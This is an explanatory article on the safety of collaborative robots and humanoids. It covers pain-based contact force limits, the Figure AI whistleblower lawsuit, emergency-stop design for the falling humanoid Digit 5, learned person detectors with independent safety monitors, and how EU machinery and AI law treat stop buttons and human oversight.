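To test trapping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod into the volunteer's body at one millimetre per second. The volunteer held a switch, much like the enabling switch on a robot, and squeezed it fully when the pressure began to hurt, which made the rod spring back. To test blows, the researchers swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense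 their muscles before a blow.

The force at which pain began varied widely between people. When a foam pad 30 millimetres across pressed on the breastbone, the average was 65 N, with a standard deviation of 34 N. On the forehead, the average was 77 N and the standard deviation 58 N. At many points, women felt pain at lower forces than men. For a steady push on the breastbone, the model the researchers fitted to their data gives a limit of about 50 N for an all-female workforce and nearly 100 N for an all-male one.

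Behrens and colleagues proposed new limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. They chose the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, as ISO/TS 15066 does for its pressure limits. About three in four people would already feel slight pain at such a limit, so describing it as "below the onset of pain" is accurate for only a minority.

The limits they propose for the trunk are well below the existing ones. At the breastbone, they suggest 80 N for trapping and 110 N for a blow, while the specification allows 140 N and 280 N for the chest. By their model, about 95 per cent of that workforce would feel pain at the breastbone before a steady push reached 140 N. Replacing 280 N with 110 N in the worked example would cut the robot's top speed from 0.58 to 0.23 metres per second. The pad of the forefinger was tougher than expected, and its proposed limit for a blow is 390 N.

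The practice of doubling the limit for a brief blow was reasonably accurate on average. For blunt contact, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in a blow as in a steady push, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the point on the body. At the breastbone it was about 1.3, so doubling the limit there permits more pain than intended.

The Mainz pressures also look doubtful. Behrens and colleagues repeated that test on 11 people with the same shape of plunger, and the Mainz thresholds were on average almost three times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz threshold was nearly seven times as high, and it did not fit the much lower force that the Mainz team had measured at the same point. Eleven people is a small group, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 points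 and got results much closer to those from Magdeburg. If the Mainz values are too high, the pressure limits based on them are too lax.

The 2025 edition of the standard kept the old limits, so a robot can comply with it and still hurt most of the people it bumps into. The insurers have passed the newer results to the standards committees for the next revision.

### Pain as a stand-in for injury

Pain is a difficult basis for a safety limit because people report it differently, mood and attention affect it, and it starts well before any damage. Behrens and colleagues cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain. They expect pain limits to make robots slow, and ask whether future standards should also allow slightly more severe contact.

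One alternative is to limit energy, since car-crash research has produced decades of data on how it relates to injury. These data vary less from person to person because a fracture, unlike pain, can be identified without relying on the person's own judgment. However, Zanella and colleagues note that the data come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so they provide little information about bruises. An energy limit also ignores the shape of the object, even though a needle hurts much more than a foam ball that delivers the same energy.

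Defenders of pain limits argue that a robot that stays below the pain threshold will not injure anyone. Researchers can also find that threshold without harming volunteers. None of the 112 people in Magdeburg had a visible skin mark. But the claim that pain always comes before injury was an assumption until Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) tested it in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*. They swung a pendulum at four points on the hands and arms of 22 volunteers, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They compared the existing pain limits with the level at which a quarter of people would be injured. The pain limits gave suitable protection, though not at every point.

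Financial interests may also shape this debate. According to slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the robot maker KUKA and the carmaker Daimler supported its work on injury, while accident insurers commissioned the work on pain. Firms that build or use robots gain from higher limits, and insurers pay for the injuries. These interests help explain why the choice between the two sets of measurements is contested, but they are no reason to doubt either set.

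The evidence suggests that the present limits are too high to prevent pain on the trunk but probably low enough to prevent most bruises there. Multiplying the proposed 110 N limit for a blow to the breastbone by a rough factor of three gives 330 N, which is above the 280 N now permitted. However, the margin is small, and the 2023 study did not test that part of the body. The evidence is stronger for the hand and arm, except at the points where Behrens and colleagues found that pain limits fell short.

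### Measuring a blow in the workplace

A calculation is only a starting point, because the formula reduces a person to one mass and one spring. Before people work beside the robot, the installer has to check how hard it actually hits. ISO published a test method for this, ISO/PAS 5672, in 2023. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 also has an annex on validating applications that rely on power and force limiting.

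The installer puts a measuring device where the robot could hit a person and runs the robot into it at working speed. A spring in the device imitates the stiffness of the body, and a rubber layer on the front imitates soft tissue. A sensor behind the spring records the force, and a pressure-sensitive film shows whether an edge or a screw head concentrates it in one spot.

How the installer mounts the device depends on the type of accident being tested. COVR, a European project on robot safety, published a protocol for each of two types. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* covers a body part trapped against an obstacle, and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) covers one that is free to move. The arm's effective mass changes with its position, so a test at one point on its path does not show that the arm is safe at other points.

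The spring used for measurement should match the stiffness of the body part at risk. DGUV found that companies often measure with only two springs, both at the stiff end of the range. In the collision formula, force rises with the square root of stiffness, so a spring as stiff as a skull registers about 2.4 times the force that a chest would receive in the same blow. Using that spring to assess a chest impact would, on its own, make the robot slower than necessary. DGUV warns that mistaken assessments can also lead to settings that let the robot put more stress on people than the limits permit.

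DGUV (2022) has drafted a guide for converting the readings to the stiffness of real body regions. Its research institute found that the usual combination of spring and rubber matches some regions poorly, so it also built a measuring device that behaves more like a human body.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

These limits became part of a public dispute on 21 November 2025, when Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also claims that it rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Figure has said that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations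 are false.

Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests on a model called F.02. According to the technology site Futurism, the complaint describes blows "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports a further allegation that the forces were more than twice those needed to break an adult's skull.

The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and struck a steel refrigerator door, but reports differ on the damage. Newsio quotes the complaint as saying the robot carved a quarter-inch gash (about 6 mm), while Robotics and Automation News, citing Futurism, gives three quarters of an inch (about 19 mm). DDG, a law firm that summarised the case, describes a deep dent and says the blow narrowly missed an employee. DDG also lists allegations that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and removed a safety feature.

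Even if the court accepts all of this, twenty times a pain threshold could mean 1,300 N if the threshold is the 65 N limit for the face, or 8,800 N if it is the 440 N limit for a blow to the thigh. The gash is weak evidence of how much force the robot used, because a hard corner can mark steel at a force that would leave no mark from a padded hand. A robot that works behind a fence does not have to meet the contact limits.

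The claim would matter most for a humanoid meant to work among people. Force is proportional to speed in the collision formula, so a robot that hits with twenty times the allowed force would have to move at a twentieth of its speed, which few buyers would want, or become much lighter or softer.

### What the robot is holding

The limits are designed for brief, accidental contact, but someone who guides a robot arm by hand for an hour touches it constantly and on purpose. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards do little to address this kind of contact, which may strain muscles and joints without exceeding a collision limit.

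The limits also depend on what the gripper holds. In theory, the pressure limit covers a knife. One centimetre of a blade edge 0.1 millimetres wide has an area of 0.01 square centimetres. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 80 N per square centimetre for a blow to the breastbone, which would permit a force of 0.8 N, roughly the weight of 80 millilitres of water.

No arm could do useful work under such a limit, and ISO/TS 15066 rules out sharp shapes on the robot. But the sensors in an arm's joints measure force, and the same force gives the same reading whether the arm holds a spoon or a knife. Unless someone updates the safety settings when the tool changes, the arm will move the knife at the speed that was safe for the spoon.

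The force and pressure limits don't cover heat. In its introduction to Part 2, ISO contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. Under the collision formula, the bolt counts as safer because it adds less mass to the arm. A hot pan burns skin even at a force far too light to trigger a protective stop, so whoever plans the task has to shield the pan or keep people away while the arm carries it.

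## Stopping Digit, a humanoid that falls when its power is cut

A factory arm can lose power safely because it stands on a fixed base and its brakes clamp the joints. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep adjusting its legs, so engineers call it dynamically stable. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers industrial robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics builds to move boxes in factories and warehouses, is one such robot.

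A category 0 stop, which cuts motor power at once, can therefore make a walking robot fall. If its joints go limp, its knees buckle. If brakes lock every joint, it may topple because its weight is often not above its feet in mid-stride. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety controllers, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. For example, someone might press the button because the robot is about to drop a box on a colleague's foot, and the robot could then fall on the colleague.

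A worker should be able to press a factory emergency stop without first considering how the machine will react. Digit undermines this principle because it falls when its power is cut. If the button is on the robot's body, the person pressing it is standing where the robot could land.

### The energy of a fall

Digit 5, which Agility announced on 15 September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor when it stands, about half its height, and 0.15 metres above the floor when it lies flat. The energy that a fall releases is the robot's mass times the acceleration of gravity times the drop:

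$$E = m g\,\Delta h = 129 \times 9.81 \times 0.75 \approx 950 \text{ joules}$$

If the true centre of mass is 10 centimetres higher or lower, the result changes by about 130 joules. In the collision model behind the contact limits, a brief blow to the chest at the permitted 280 N puts about 1.6 joules into the tissue. The fall releases about 600 times as much. Most of that energy would go into the floor and the robot's frame, but one hundredth of it would still be six times what the chest limit allows.

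A rigid pole as tall as Digit 5, tipping over from a lean of 5 degrees, would take about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, and its top would land at about 7 metres per second. A person watching might have time to step aside, but someone with their back turned would not. A robot already walking towards them would reach the floor sooner.

### From a remote control to a seated robot

According to Agility Robotics, Digit's only safety function up to the third generation was a remote emergency stop, so safety depended on the person holding the remote. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. If Digit lost its connection to the controller, it fell, which created risks that Agility says it had not previously accounted for.

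A cut cable stops a factory arm safely, but the same kind of fault can make a humanoid fall, so each lost connection creates a new hazard.

Agility next put the safety controller inside the robot and gave it a category 1 stop, which also works if the robot loses communication. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The controller's safety functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and customers' staff received a control pendant that let them intervene.

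In a controlled stop, an arm needs only working drives to slow down, and its brakes then hold it in place. A humanoid also needs working balance software and enough battery power, and before the power goes off, it must reach a posture it can hold without motors. If the original fault is in the balance software, the safety controller may have no good option. Agility did not consider the category 1 stop enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

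Digit 5 is supposed to work without them. The robot uses sensors and AI software to detect people, then moves out of the way, halts or sits down. An independent safety controller oversees these responses and triggers them when someone comes too close. The robot also uses visual and sound signals to show where it is about to move. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, presents this approach as a move away from the on/off switch. The robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects.

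If the robot halts on its feet, its motors have to stay on, so the halt resembles a category 2 stop, which is not allowed as an emergency stop. Sitting down makes a later loss of power less dangerous. If sitting lowered the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 metres, a robot that then tipped over would release about 380 joules instead of 950. But sitting takes time and power, and a 129-kilogram robot could crush someone's foot as it lowers itself.

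People will still be able to stop Digit 5 themselves. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics, which will supply a pendant for stopping a robot and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors.

### What Agility claims and what others have certified

Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that a robot shares a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. The term does not cover deliberate contact, so it is a weaker guarantee than power and force limiting. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive calls cooperative safety a hard problem and says "we have solved it."

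Nobody has yet certified that solution. Velagapudi says Agility is still building the safety case, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough. The chip company NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit 5's detection system, says its own inspectors are examining Digit's safety software before final certification by a third party. In its announcement, Agility says only that Digit 5 is "expected" to carry a CE mark, which it needs for sale in the European Union.

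The announcement also says that Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent field evaluation on a customer's production line, against safety standards administered by OSHA, the American workplace regulator. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* attributes this result to Digit 4, not the new Digit 5. Digit 4 worked behind barriers, so its evaluation could not have shown that Digit 5 reliably detects people.

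Agility expects to give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to make it generally available by the end of that year. The company has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls.

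Agility also points to more than 65,000 hours of operation by earlier robots. These hours are good evidence of whether Digit can carry boxes, but much weaker evidence of whether it is safe near people. By a standard statistical rule, if a machine runs for $N$ hours without a certain kind of failure, its rate of that failure is below $3/N$ per hour, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the 65,000 hours included no dangerous failures, they would show only that the rate was below about 46 per million hours. Performance level d, the default for a protective stop on an industrial robot, allows at most one per million hours.

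Reaching that level by experience alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would need about ten months to log those hours, and the people around them would be exposed to any failures in the meantime. Agility therefore needs another kind of evidence before it removes the barriers.

### A learned detector in the safety chain

Engineers can calculate how often a factory's light curtain will fail. Digit 5 instead uses a learned detector to find people. The safety controller is still separate from the software that plans the robot's work, but it can respond only to people the detector has found. The detector may miss someone even when every component is working, perhaps because the person is crouching behind a pallet in a way its training images did not include.

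*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to guard a machine that AI controls. Digit's earlier safety controller is a conventional safety function of this kind, whereas the new detector puts AI inside the safety function. The document is a technical report, a type of publication that offers guidance and imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

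A more developed document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being prepared. According to ISO/IEC, it will cover methods, architectures and risk factors for AI inside safety functions, with details on machine learning. One part will give guidance and another will give examples of application. Comments on the draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

Agility contributes to this specification and wants it to address both testing and monitoring. Developers should measure how well the AI performs, including how reliably the system detects the AI's failures, and identify the causes of the failures that remain. They should then keep monitoring the robots at work, because a model's performance can drift and customers' buildings will contain unanticipated situations.

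The first of these is difficult because the detector must almost never miss a person. Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure. To stay within one dangerous failure per million hours, the detector could miss only one person in ten million. Testing it on ten million photographs would not prove that it meets this rate, because many would show similar people in similar light, and a detector that fails on one may fail on all the others like it. Combining different kinds of sensor helps only if they do not miss the same person for the same reason. Velagapudi said that Digit 5 uses several types of vision-based sensor but would not name them.

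### How NVIDIA Halos handles an unreliable detector

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a set of hardware and software for building safety functions that use AI. Its computer, IGX Thor, contains a "safety island", a small processor that is physically isolated from the main processor running the AI and has its own power, clocks and connections. If the main processor crashes, the safety island can still send a stop signal.

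NVIDIA illustrates the method with a forklift that loads trailers. Cameras in the building feed a learned system that detects and tracks people. A second program checks whether the detector's results are reliable, and raises an alarm if a camera is blocked, a connection drops or the images no longer resemble the training data, for instance because a light has gone out. A simple program on the safety island uses both inputs to determine what the forklift may do. This program has a fixed set of states and rules, so engineers can examine it much as they would a conventional safety controller.

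The monitor can catch a detector working in bad conditions, but it may not catch one that misses a person in good light. When the cameras show an empty loading area, the forklift system also mutes the forklift's onboard sensors so that it can move faster inside the trailer. If the cameras miss a person, those sensors won't protect that person either. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected this safety concept.

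If the forklift's cameras become unreliable, the system falls back on those onboard sensors. Agility uses IGX Thor and Halos software differently, for detection on board the robot, so Digit 5 needs a different fallback. The obvious one is to sit down whenever the detector is unreliable, but if Digit did this every time it met steam, its owners would soon get annoyed and might ask for a less sensitive monitor.

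Part of the evidence for Digit 5 will come from NVIDIA's own Inspection Lab, an accredited body that checks whether a customer has integrated the Halos components correctly. The customer takes the lab's certificate to an outside agency, which certifies the finished system. NVIDIA also says it leads work on TS 22440 and contributes to ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for dynamically stable robots. Standards committees need experts from industry, but NVIDIA is helping to write the rules for judging its own product and also carrying out the first inspection, so the outside agency's judgment should carry much more weight than the lab's.

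### Wheels, a controlled collapse and learned falling

The simplest way to prevent a fall is to use wheels instead of legs. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes robots from the Californian firm Dexmate that have long arms on a wheeled base. The battery and electronics are low in the base, and the company's co-founder says that the robot "will not fall." Such a robot can use an ordinary category 0 stop, at least on level ground and with a load that does not tip it over. It cannot climb stairs, but warehouses have few of them.

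The German company NEURA Robotics makes an 80-kilogram two-legged robot called 4NE1. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If it can't, the company's founder, David Reger, says it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The fall would still release several hundred joules, but into the floor beneath the robot instead of a person standing a metre away. Reger gave no test results, and the robot would have to control its collapse with at least one joint already broken.

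In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a robot's falls from its tilt and joint movements, and a second network to control the landing. They trained both in simulation, on falls that followed pushes, slips, trips and sensor errors. In testing, the first network gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning before impact and raised a false alarm in 0.06 per cent of stable states. The second network then took over from the walking controller and moved the robot's arms, legs and waist so that its sturdier parts hit the ground first.

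In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 N, which was 68 per cent less than when the robot kept trying to walk and 59 per cent less than with damping, a simpler method in which the motors only resist movement. The researchers also pushed and tripped a real Unitree G1 humanoid and measured impulse, which is force added up over time. Their method reduced peak impulse by 22 per cent compared with damping. The reduction in simulation was similar, at 18 per cent, so the simulation seems to have been realistic on that measure. However, the 68 per cent reduction in force was measured only in simulation and against the worst alternative.

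Meng and colleagues designed their method to protect the robot. Training penalised a blow to the head or hands a thousand times as heavily as one to the shins or shoulders, because the head and hands are expensive and fragile. It did not penalise hitting a bystander, so a robot that throws out its elbows to protect its cameras might strike someone it would otherwise have missed. The method also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Digit 5 is far heavier than the 30 to 80 kilograms that Meng and colleagues give for full-scale humanoids.

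The robot in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to form a triangle with its arms, which distributed the impact over several joints, and to spread its legs to lower its centre of mass. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares active methods with a G1 whose motors produced no torque, which is close to what a category 0 stop does. Accelerations and joint forces were higher in the limp robot than under any of the active methods.

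Learned falling needs power, so a category 0 stop would disable it just as the robot began to fall. Padding would still work. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), researchers fitted soft protectors to a humanoid called PM01 and tested it in falls that included sudden power loss. The robot fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. Padding probably also reduces harm to a person the robot lands on, because it spreads the force over a larger area, but the researchers were checking for damage to the robot.

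### What ISO 25785-1 has to settle

Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International says no existing standard fully covers the risk that a robot will lose its balance. In slides titled *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he ranks stability as the main safety concern for humanoids. He proposes that some organisations define how to measure stability, while ISO and others define how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable.

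ISO 25785-1 is the planned international safety standard for these robots in industry, and Agility leads part of the work on it. The committee is reviewing a draft, which national members must then vote on. ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to Mint. If Agility and ISO both keep to their schedules, Digit 5 will be on general sale for at least several months before the standard is published.

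The standard will have to specify what an emergency stop should do to a robot that cannot stand without power. If it requires the power to be cut eventually, it needs to specify how long the robot may take to reach a safe posture and what happens if it cannot. If it allows the motors to stay on, it must specify how people can be sure the robot will not move again. It will also need a fall test that measures the danger to bystanders, and a rule for the distance between people and a robot that might topple. Some of these requirements may have to wait for a separate Part 2, which ISO plans to write on integrating these robots into workplaces.

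Bivans wants standards to rely less on abrupt stops. He favours a layer of software that takes the robot's balance, speed and surroundings into account and slows or redirects it before a hazard becomes urgent. This makes sense for a machine that may fall when it stops. But his company sells such systems, and each judgment added to the safety function is another that could be wrong. The robot should still have a red button that starts a controlled descent in case the software misjudges the situation.

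### Mishaps in public and who could reach a stop

Several humanoids have behaved unexpectedly in front of an audience in 2026. Mint mentions one that danced uncontrollably at a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Khaama Press, citing Fox News and online videos, describes a third, which kicked towards the engineer operating it at a demonstration in China. He dodged the first kick, but another knocked the remote control out of his hands. He picked it up and regained control, and the demonstration went on. Khaama Press reports no injuries and no official explanation of the cause.

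These brief accounts of viral videos do not show whether the software, the operator or the planned routine was at fault. Humanoid makers say they know of no serious injuries or deaths caused by these robots. That is some reassurance, but the makers can report only the cases they have heard about, and Digit has so far worked behind barriers.

ISO 25785-1 would probably not have applied to any of the three events. It covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A diner or a child's parent is unlikely to know where a robot's stop button is, and they would have to step within range of the robot's arms and legs to press one on its body. If the button cut the power, the robot might fall on them or on the child.

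The engineer could stop the robot with his remote until it kicked the remote out of his hands. A second person standing further away with another remote could have stopped it while he picked his up.

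## What European law requires of a stop button

A company that wants to sell a humanoid like Digit in the European Union has to consider two laws on stopping it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines and replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. An amendment in July 2026 changed how the two laws interact, so the AI Act's rule on stop buttons no longer applies directly to safety systems in machines.

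### Stopping an AI system and stopping a machine

Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Many high-risk systems have no moving parts. For example, a recruiter might stop a program that screens job applications to keep the decision with a person rather than to prevent an injury.

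Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must allow people to avert "actual or impending danger". It must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Most of the other requirements match those of ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard. The rule covers even a metal press with no software. It exempts hand-held machines and machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

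The two laws therefore define failure differently. If a robot packs the wrong boxes all night and nobody can overrule it, but it hurts no one, its emergency stop may still fully meet the Machinery Regulation. Under Article 14, an overseer's inability to override a high-risk system is a defect even if nobody gets hurt.

The Machinery Regulation also bars control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" from making the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". If software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. It must also be possible "at all times to correct" the machine "in order to maintain its inherent safety".

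### How the 2026 Omnibus moved machinery

Before the amendment, a learned safety system in a machine would have come under both laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the EU's product safety laws. The high-risk requirements generally apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, and Article 14 is not among them. A Council announcement, posted by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, describes machinery products as "exempted from direct applicability" of the AI Act.

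The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14. It must do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

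The Commission could copy the stop-button clause word for word, or it could decide that the existing emergency stop is enough. The second option would leave out the ability to override or reverse a decision, which an emergency stop does not provide. If the Commission misses its deadline, nothing in the amended AI Act would make Article 14 apply to machinery in the meantime.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the supporting standards were late. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), notes that the final text sets fixed dates, whereas the Commission had proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards and guidance were ready.

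### A warehouse humanoid with a learned detector

Suppose a company sells a humanoid robot that carries boxes in warehouses and sits down when its learned detector finds someone close by. The Machinery Regulation applies to the robot, but Article 14 does not apply directly to the detector.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation | Every robot first placed on the EU market from this date must comply |
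| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | None, unless the robot also has a function on that list, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in products, and the deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | New robots must meet the added requirements if the detector counts as high-risk |

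A robot sold in autumn 2027 would therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping and self-evolving behaviour, but probably no rules derived from Article 14.

Who assesses the robot depends on whether its detector is "self-evolving". For most machines, the manufacturer does its own assessment and affixes the CE mark. But if a machine has an embedded system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that performs a safety function, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent certifier that a member state has approved for the task. The notified body can examine the design, check each machine or approve the manufacturer's quality system. It assesses only the learned safety system, so the manufacturer still assesses the rest of the robot. If the company bought a detector that a notified body had already assessed,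 building it into the robot would not by itself require a second assessment.

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a detector that goes on learning in the warehouse, but it is less clear whether it covers one that a company trains once and then freezes until the next update. One of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal text, excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving" from third-party assessment, which seems to exempt a frozen detector. However, the exclusion is limited to software programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which hardly describes a neural network. Another recital justifies third-party assessment partly by the systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both properties.

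Whether a frozen detector counts as "self-evolving" affects which rules it must meet, as well as the certifier's fee. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen detector doesn't need one, it isn't high-risk, and the requirements that the Commission adds in 2028 won't apply to it. The company could then certify its own detector and never have to meet any version of Article 14. This would be a poor outcome, because a frozen detector can miss a worker just as easily as one that is still learning. The Commission could prevent it by stating that "self-evolving" includes systems whose behaviour came from training.

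The policy that plans the robot's work gets less outside scrutiny than the detector. Carrying boxes is not a safety function, so a notified body does not have to assess a learned policy that does only this, even if the robot could drop a box on someone. The manufacturer must still include that risk in its own assessment.

### What compliance with a standard proves

The Machinery Regulation sets goals but gives few numbers. An engineer cannot tell from "as quickly as possible" whether 0.3 seconds is quick enough. Harmonised standards provide such detail. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard and, if the result is satisfactory, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

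EN ISO 10218-1:2025, the European edition of the standard for industrial robots, has an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. If the annex matches a clause to the requirement for emergency stops, a manufacturer that follows the clause is presumed to meet that requirement and does not have to show separately that its stop is good enough. This presumption does not cover requirements missing from the annex, and it does not apply at all until the Commission publishes the standard's reference. A mapping to the old Directive would not by itself create a presumption under the new Regulation.

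Authorities can still challenge a product that is presumed to comply, or the standard itself. Manufacturers also do not have to follow the standard if they show in their technical file that another solution meets the requirements. The maker of the warehouse humanoid will have to do this for balance, because ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that can fall over, is not due until mid-2028. For the detector, EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

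In the United States, no federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before it goes on sale. OSHA regulates employers, not robot makers, and has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and disconnecting power, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, although inspectors can use it as evidence that an employer should have known about a hazard. Article 14 has no federal counterpart. An American warehouse could therefore start using the humanoid sooner, but its owner would have to judge the detector without a notified body's report.

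### A safe state for a robot that balances

Article 14 refers to a "safe state", and so does the Machinery Regulation in its rules for people who supervise autonomous mobile machines remotely. Neither law defines this state for a robot that falls when its power goes off. The Machinery Regulation does require that machines be stable enough not to fall and that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation. Read strictly, these rules might keep every two-legged robot away from people. But where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible.

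Cutting the power immediately would make a walking humanoid fall, which creates an additional risk. The regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, and sitting down could be one. After a normal stop, power to the motors concerned must be cut, and a seated robot can lose power without falling. A controlled descent followed by a power cut therefore seems to fit the regulation best, but the regulation sets no limit on how long the descent may take.

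However, the regulation's chapter on mobile machines states that the section on stopping "does not apply to the travelling function". This makes sense for a forklift, whose brakes have their own rules. But a humanoid's legs both move it and hold it up while its arms work, so it is unclear where travelling ends. On a literal reading, the emergency stop rule covers the arms but not walking, which would come under a looser duty to slow down, stop and stay put safely on any ground and with any load for which the robot is designed.

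### Whether the law requires a physical button

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a physical stop button, because it also allows "a similar procedure", which could be a command on a screen. The Machinery Regulation comes closer by requiring emergency stop devices with "clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible" controls that hold the stop command until someone releases them. A spoken "stop" would not meet this description, because nobody can see it or check that it is still engaged. The button's red colour and yellow background come from ISO 13850, a voluntary standard.

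The regulation does not specify where on a humanoid the button should be. It requires controls to be placed so that using them "cannot cause additional risk", which is an argument against relying on a button on the robot's chest. A wireless pendant keeps the person at a distance, but the regulation also requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation.

### Whether people must be able to correct the robot

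The regulation requires that it be possible "at all times to correct" a self-evolving machine, which appears to mean more than being able to stop it, but it does not specify who must be able to correct the machine or how. A worker who pushes the arm aside might satisfy the clause, and so might a manufacturer that sends out a software update a week later. The requirement covers only corrections made for safety, so it does not help a worker who merely wants the robot to stack boxes differently.

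If an autonomous mobile machine has a supervisory function, it may allow a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Another clause requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate what they are going to do and why. Its examples include words, gestures and facial expressions, but not touch.

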